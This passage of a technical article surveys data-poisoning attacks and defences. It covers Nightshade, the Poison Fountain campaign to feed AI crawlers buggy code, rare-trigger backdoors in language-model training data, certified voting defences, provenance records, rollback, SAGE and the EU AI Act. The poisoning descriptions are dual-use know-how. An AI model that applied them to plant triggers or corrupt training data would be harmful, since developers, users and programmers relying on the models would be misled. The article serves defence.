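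Like other outlier filters, perplexity filters can flag legitimate text, because part lists, computer code and writing in less common languages can all look unpredictable. An operator could instead limit who may add documents, or have the assistant report which document caused a refusal so that a person can check it. Neither measure helps much if the assistant searches the open web.

### Campaigns to spoil training data

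Some people poison training data openly, as a protest or to protect their work. The best-known tool is Nightshade, which Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in January 2024. It targets models that generate images from text. An artist might run a picture of a dog through the program, which changes the pixels slightly so that an image model's internal features for the picture resemble those for a cat. The caption is still "dog". A model trained on enough of these pictures starts to draw cats when asked for dogs.

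The Chicago team say they want to make unlicensed pictures so expensive to use that companies will pay artists instead, not to break image models. They present the tool as a last resort against companies that ignore requests not to copy a site. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt one concept in Stable Diffusion XL, then a current image generator. So few images are enough because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures of most things. The damage spread to related concepts, and poisoning many concepts at once left a model unable to produce meaningful images.

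These are laboratory results. Nightshade had more than 250,000 downloads in its first five days, but there seems to be no public evidence that it has harmed a commercial model. In 2025, Hanna Foerster and colleagues presented LightShed, a program that detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy and removed much of the alteration. This hurts artists who rely on Nightshade to keep their style from being copied. It weakens the Chicago team's economic argument less, because a company still has to check and clean the images, though an automated check may cost far less than a licence.

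Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to direct AI crawlers to poisoned text, much of it computer code with subtle errors. Its organisers are anonymous, and some reportedly work for AI companies. They want to cause damage, regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity, and consider regulation inadequate because the technology has already spread so widely.

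The finding that a few poisoned documents can affect a large model encouraged the campaigners, but it doesn't support their plan. Souly and colleagues taught models one response to a rare trigger, while Poison Fountain aims to make models worse in general, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. To supply 0.1% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens, the campaign would need to get 10 billion tokens past the filters, or about six million documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the campaign's effect on any model.

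Unlike gibberish, buggy code looks normal, so filters that judge the quality of prose may pass it, just as rewriting preserved most of the false claims in Graf and colleagues' test. But developers can run code to see whether it works, block web addresses they know are poisoned, and prefer sources with a known history.

If the campaign succeeded, programmers who unknowingly used faulty code from a poisoned model would suffer before the company that trained it, and so might their customers. Large companies can afford to clean their data, while smaller developers often depend on public datasets. Graf and colleagues warn that developers are easier to target if they publish their data sources and filters, or if they build models for languages with little text online, where a small amount of poison makes up a larger share of the data.

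## Defences that keep a deployed system useful

An operator rarely knows which kind of attack to expect, so defences that limit the damage from several kinds are especially useful. Some change how the developer trains the model. Others are ordinary good software practices, such as testing each new version before release and keeping the old one.

### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) showed how to prove that a limited number of poisoned examples can't change a particular prediction, whatever the examples contain. The developer divides the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains a separate model on each part, and returns the answer that most models give. Each poisoned example falls into only one part, so it can affect only one model.

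Suppose 35 of 50 models label an image "dog", 10 label it "cat" and the other five are split among other labels. At worst, a poisoned example turns one vote for "dog" into a vote for "cat", which reduces the lead of 25 by two. After 12 poisoned examples the count is 23 to 22 and "dog" still wins, but a thirteenth could reverse the result. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes for the top two labels, the number of poisoned examples that can't change the answer is

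(*n*₁ − *n*₂) / 2, rounded down

(If the rule for breaking ties favours the runner-up, the lead counts as one vote smaller. Here the answer is still 12.)

The proof requires that each example be assigned to a part based only on its own content. If the developer assigned examples to the parts in turn, one extra example at the start would shift all the others and change every model. Levine and Feizi added up each image's pixel values, divided the total by the number of models and used the remainder to choose the part. They also fixed the training order and the random seeds, so that a model whose data hadn't changed would come out exactly the same.

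The guarantee covers deleted examples as well as added ones. An altered example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different part. The 35 to 10 vote is therefore safe against only six altered examples.

The table gives results for three datasets. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the vote would provably still classify correctly after a given number of changes. The last column gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

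| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of the vote, no attack | Average accuracy of one model | Added or deleted examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |

More models allow a larger lead in the vote, but each has less data to learn from. This trade works well on MNIST but badly on CIFAR-10. An ordinary ResNet-18 is right about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10, and gradient cancelling with 2.9% poison reduced that to 81%. The vote of 50 models was right only 70% of the time even without an attack. Levine and Feizi used a different network, so the comparison is rough, but the defence seems to reduce accuracy more than one of the strongest known attacks does. It also wouldn't guarantee anything against that attack,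 which used about 1,500 poisoned images, because a vote of 50 models can't be guaranteed to withstand more than 25.

Total training time need not rise much, since each model is trained on only a fraction of the data. But every input has to pass through all 50 models.

The method does much better when the developer trusts the images but not the labels. Each model can then learn from all the images, ignoring their labels, and use labels only from its own part of the training data. With 1,000 models, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.0%, and certified accuracy stayed at 50% or more with up to 392 flipped labels.

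*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each example to train several models, with overlapping training sets arranged so that one example still can't affect too many models. There may not be much room for further improvement of this kind. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate many more than *N*/*n* poisoned examples in a dataset of *N*. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided each model learns from as little data as possible. If the conjecture is right, progress will come mainly from models that need fewer examples, which is consistent with the gain from unlabelled images.

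### Why a proof for each prediction isn't a proof for the service

Levine and Feizi assume that the attacker can choose a fresh set of poisoned examples for every test image. An availability attacker has to damage all the predictions with the same set, which is harder. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on accuracy under attack, and the true figure may be much higher.

Three models and three images are enough to show the difference:

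| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | right | right | wrong |
| Image B | right | wrong | right |
| Image C | wrong | right | right |

The vote is right about every image, but one poisoned example could reverse the result for any one of them, so certified accuracy against one poisoned example is zero. However, one poisoned example cannot reverse all three results. Ruining model 1 changes the result only for A and B, because model 1 was already wrong about C. Ruining model 2 or model 3 also leaves one image correct, so the worst possible accuracy is one in three.

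For availability, the useful measure is collective robustness, which is how many predictions one set of poisoned training data can spoil at once. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) mentions Hash Bagging, which aims to improve it. The upper bound that Steinhardt and colleagues derived limits the average error but not the error on any one input, and it assumes that new inputs resemble the clean training data.

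### Recording where the data came from

A provenance record shows where each training example came from, when it arrived and who has changed it since. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends keeping these records in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit. It also recommends storing a cryptographic hash of every file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

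Hashes protect against an attacker who changes data after the developer has selected it, for instance by buying lapsed web domains that hosted a dataset's pictures. The agencies say that enough domains for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one dataset. A developer who has a hash of every picture can discard any download that doesn't match, but this also discards pictures that their owners have innocently resized.

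Provenance records don't reveal poison that was in the data from the start. For the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, the record would correctly show that strangers had sent the emails, which is also true of most spam. Data from a general web crawl has no approved original to compare it with. The agencies suggest accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. That would make poisoning harder, but it would also remove most pictures that appear in only one place.

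Strict checks can help an attacker. The agencies advise developers to abort training and audit the whole database if it fails its certificate check. This is sensible when somebody may have changed the data, but it also lets an attacker who can tamper with one record delay the next version of the model.

The records may be most valuable after an attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe "poison forensics", which traces a deployed model's errors back to the training examples that caused them. The operator can then use the records to find other examples from the same source.

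### Testing each new version

In the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues collected, attackers relied on models that kept updating after release. The NSA and its partners therefore recommend revalidating a model whenever new data or user feedback goes into it.

The trusted test set should come from a separate source outside the retraining loop, so that the attacker can't supply examples. People should check its labels, and no automatic process should add to it. Testing on this set would detect the dictionary attack and reveal if a network had been trained on unlearnable images. It would miss a planted trigger, as well as damage to a small group of users unless the developer included, say, 200 examples from each important group and reported each group's error rate separately.

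Testing a new model on the same examples as the previous one reveals smaller losses in accuracy than testing them on separate sets. Suppose both models are right about 95% of the time on 10,000 examples. The new model gets 60 wrong that the old one got right, and 40 right that the old one got wrong, for a net loss of 20 examples, or 0.2 percentage points. With separate test sets of that size, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.3 points, so a 0.2-point loss could easily be noise. On the same set, only the 100 examples where exactly one model is right affect the difference. The standard error of the net loss is then about √100, or 10 examples, so a loss of 20 is about two standard errors, which is large enough to investigate.

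This comparison misses an attacker who does a little damage in each update, so the operator also needs an old version as a fixed reference.

### Gradual release and rollback

Software companies often release a new version to a small share of users first. A spam filter that handles 100,000 messages a day could send 1% of them to the new model. If 990 of those 1,000 messages were harmless and poisoning had raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%, the new model would flag about 99 harmless messages instead of about 10.

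A partial release catches damage that appears only on real inputs, which even a good test set may not represent. It misses a trigger that the attacker saves until the full release, and it is slow to reveal harm to small groups. If the new model handles 1,000 messages a day and one in 200 is in Welsh, it receives only about five Welsh messages a day. A company that doesn't want to experiment on its users can run the new model silently alongside the old one and compare their answers, but this means doing the computation twice.

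Rollback means returning to an earlier version of the model when the new one fails. It undoes the damage from a poisoned update within minutes, but only if the operator has kept the old model along with its thresholds and other settings. It doesn't help against a flood of false alarms or an attack on confidence scores, because the old model is usually just as vulnerable to those. It also fails if the poison is older than the oldest saved version. The next retraining will bring the damage back unless the operator removes the poison from the data.

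If a rise in alarms is enough to trigger automatic rollback, an attacker can send a flood of odd inputs during every release and keep the operator on an ageing model. Before rolling back, a person should check whether the old model raises the same alarms on those inputs.

### Using a few verified examples to clean the data

After a rollback, the operator has a poisoned dataset, but investigators may have found only a handful of the poisoned examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses those few to find the rest.

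Their method starts with a network that turns images into lists of numbers, so that similar images get similar lists. The researchers trained it on a separate dataset, CIFAR-100, and then compared every suspect image with the verified ones:

poison score = Σ *w*ⱼ*g*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ, where *w*ⱼ = exp(τ × similarity to verified image *j*)

Here *g*ⱼ is 1 if verified image *j* is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ sets how much the most similar images dominate the score. SAGE deletes any image that scores 0.5 or more. Suppose there are two poisoned and 20 clean verified images, and τ is 13. An image equally similar to all of them scores 2/22, or 0.09, so SAGE keeps it. If an image has a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned ones and 0.5 to the clean ones, it scores 0.95 and is deleted.

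In tests of three attacks without triggers, SAGE used those 22 verified images to find, on average, at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images among 50,000 from CIFAR-10. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in total, of which 35% to 51% were harmless. It deleted far fewer harmless images than EPIC, a filter that uses no verified examples and deleted more than 19,000 images in some of the same tests. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half the poisoned images but still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

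Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 0.3 and 5.1 points lower with SAGE than with no defence. Deleting training images can hardly explain the larger losses, because in one of those tests another filter deleted only about 205 of the 50,000 images and accuracy still fell by about five points. Something else probably differed between the defended and undefended training runs.

These tests included only integrity attacks, so it isn't certain that SAGE would work against poison meant to ruin a whole model. It might do well against something like the VirusTotal samples, which had very similar code. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though each might then do less harm.

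Somebody also has to verify the first examples correctly, which is difficult when the alterations are subtle. In an earlier study that the researchers cite, professional inspectors missed more than 86% of poisoned images of this type. The verified examples have to be varied too. When they didn't represent every class equally, SAGE deleted roughly 1,500 to 2,200 clean images. A company that verified only English emails might lose its Welsh ones again.

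### What to monitor

Once a model is in use, the operator usually doesn't know the right answers, so accuracy is hard to track directly. Four other measurements are easier to collect, but each misses some problems.

| Measurement | An attack that changes it | An attack that can leave it unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate on known harmless inputs | Dictionary attack on a spam filter | Flood of altered messages, which affects only the attacker's own inputs |
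| Abstention rate | Trigger that makes certification fail | Poison that makes the model confidently wrong |
| Distribution of confidence | Attack that raises or lowers every score | Attack that swaps high and low scores in equal numbers |
| Alarms per source | Flood from a few hijacked devices | Flood from thousands of new accounts |

To measure the false-positive rate, the operator can send 1,000 known harmless inputs through the live system every day. If the normal rate is 1%, about 10 of them will raise alarms. A rule that warns staff at 20 alarms would go off by chance only about once a year, but would almost certainly go off on the first day if the rate rose to 3%. Monitoring has a base-rate problem too, because an operator who applies equally strict rules to 200 measurements, such as four for each of 50 customers, would get about five false warnings a week.

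The confidence distribution can look normal during a serious attack. The insurer's system normally acted on 7,000 letters, 70 of them wrongly, and sent the model's other 930 wrong answers to staff. If an attacker raised the confidence of those 930 and lowered that of 930 right answers, 7,000 letters would still be above the threshold, but 1,000 of the automatic decisions would be wrong, or 14% instead of 1%. To catch this, someone has to check a random sample of automatic decisions. A sample of 100 would contain about 14 errors instead of one.

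Abstention rates and alarms are more informative when the operator breaks them down by customer, device and type of input. Combining measurements also helps identify the attack. For example, if alarms rise but known harmless inputs still pass, the problem probably lies in the new inputs, and a rollback won't solve it.

### Planning the fallback for a bad day

Few companies will follow Lorenz and colleagues' advice to keep a fallback that can handle the full load, because the company with 10,000 requests a day would have to pay about 95 reviewers to sit idle.

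A cheaper plan combines several fallbacks. Suppose the company has five reviewers and can call in 25 more, and each handles 100 requests a day. During an attack, the model still answers 400 requests and abstains on 9,600. The reviewers take the 3,000 most important, and a simple rule handles the remaining 6,600. If the model is right 95% of the time, the reviewers 98% and the rule 70%, the system is right about 79% of the time. Without the extra reviewers, it would be right about 72% of the time. These averages understate the gain in usefulness, because the reviewers would handle the decisions that matter most.

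The company could make the 6,600 requests wait instead. After a two-day attack, 13,200 would be waiting. With all 30 reviewers still at work and 500 new requests arriving each day, clearing the backlog would take more than five days. That delay might be acceptable for insurance letters but not for alarms at a power station.

Reserve staff cost money even if no attack comes. If a reviewer costs $200 a day, 25 idle reviewers cost about $1.8 million a year. Keeping 25 on call at a tenth of that rate costs about $180,000. If each day of attack without them would cost the company $100,000, the on-call team pays for itself if there are two days of attack a year, and the permanent team if there are 18.

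The fallback also has to be independent of the model. A simpler filter trained on the same poisoned emails may fail at the same time. The only convincing way to test the fallback is to switch the model off for an hour on a quiet day and see whether the work still gets done.

### Official guidance and the evidence

Vassilev and colleagues recommend sanitization, voting among models and robust training, but acknowledge that each has limits. They describe attackers in federated learning who design their updates to get past protective averaging rules. They also cite a proof that no general defence is possible against some attacks on a single subgroup of inputs. These attacks require little knowledge of the model, and the amount of poisoned data they need depends on the size of the subgroup, not the whole dataset. Standard performance measures could easily miss the damage.

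One suggestion from the NSA and its partners, adding clean data to outnumber the poison, fits the evidence less well. It should help against poison meant to lower accuracy in general, but it did not stop the rare trigger in Souly and colleagues' experiment.

The agencies also recommend combining several models, because poison may affect only some of them. But Levine and Feizi's proof depends on training the models on separate data. Five models trained on the same poisoned emails could easily share the same mistakes.

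The agencies' advice on telling attacks from natural change is riskier. They write that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be attacks. This may be true on average, but an attacker can avoid suspicion by making changes slowly. An operator would do better to find out which data sources are causing a slow decline. The guidance also doesn't cover gradual release, rollback or fallback capacity, which matter most once an attack has succeeded.

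### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act will make some of these precautions compulsory for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and the system's instructions must state its accuracy. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, but the article doesn't require them.

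A separate rule requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, as could happen if a spam filter retrained on its own classifications. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) identifies such feedback loops as one cause of change in the data a model receives.

The article sets no numerical limits. It requires providers to declare the "relevant accuracy metrics", and their choice of metrics matters a great deal. For an alarm system, the false-positive rate and precision would be much more informative than overall accuracy.

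None of these requirements applies yet. Under an amending regulation of July 2026 on EUR-Lex, Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives credit scoring and recruitment as examples of the Annex III uses, and medical devices and lifts as examples of the products. An ordinary spam filter would probably fall outside both groups.

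The dates are fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. High-risk systems on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

### The main defences compared

The costs below are those that an operator pays when nobody is attacking.

| Defence | Attack it addresses | Evidence | Cost in normal use |
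|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models and a vote (Levine and Feizi) | Small amounts of poison of any kind | Proof for single predictions; on CIFAR-10, half the images withstand nine added examples | 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10; every input runs through 50 models |
| RONI | Dictionary attack | Removed every attack message in tests | Rejects about 3% of ordinary training messages; training took about 100 times longer |
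| Outlier filters | Crude poison far from the normal data | Failed against attackers who designed poison to pass them | Can delete rare but genuine examples |
| SAGE (Han and colleagues) | Poison that resembles confirmed examples | Found at least 96% of poison on CIFAR-10 and half on Tiny ImageNet; no tests on availability attacks | Expert checking; deletes some clean data |
| Provenance records and hashes | Changes to data after selection | Hashes reliably reveal changes; no measurement of how much usefulness they preserve | Record-keeping; loses data that owners have innocently changed |
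| Trusted tests and comparison with earlier models | Poison that lowers accuracy in general | Statistical calculation; weak against triggers and harm to small groups | People must label and renew the examples |
| Gradual release and rollback | Poisoned updates | Common software practice; no controlled test against these attacks | Slower updates; storage for old versions |
| Grouping, quotas and ranking of alerts | Floods of false alarms | Queueing calculations | Leaves some alerts unread |
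| Median in batch normalisation | Malicious inputs in a shared batch | Error rate of 70% instead of 82% under attack on ImageNet-C | Three points more errors on ImageNet-C |
| Adversarial training | Altered inputs, including attacks on confidence | Calibration error of 0.43 instead of 0.61 under attack on CIFAR-100 | Nine points of accuracy in the same test; slower training |
| Reserve fallback capacity | Forced abstention and most other failures | Capacity arithmetic; no field trial | Pay for staff on call |
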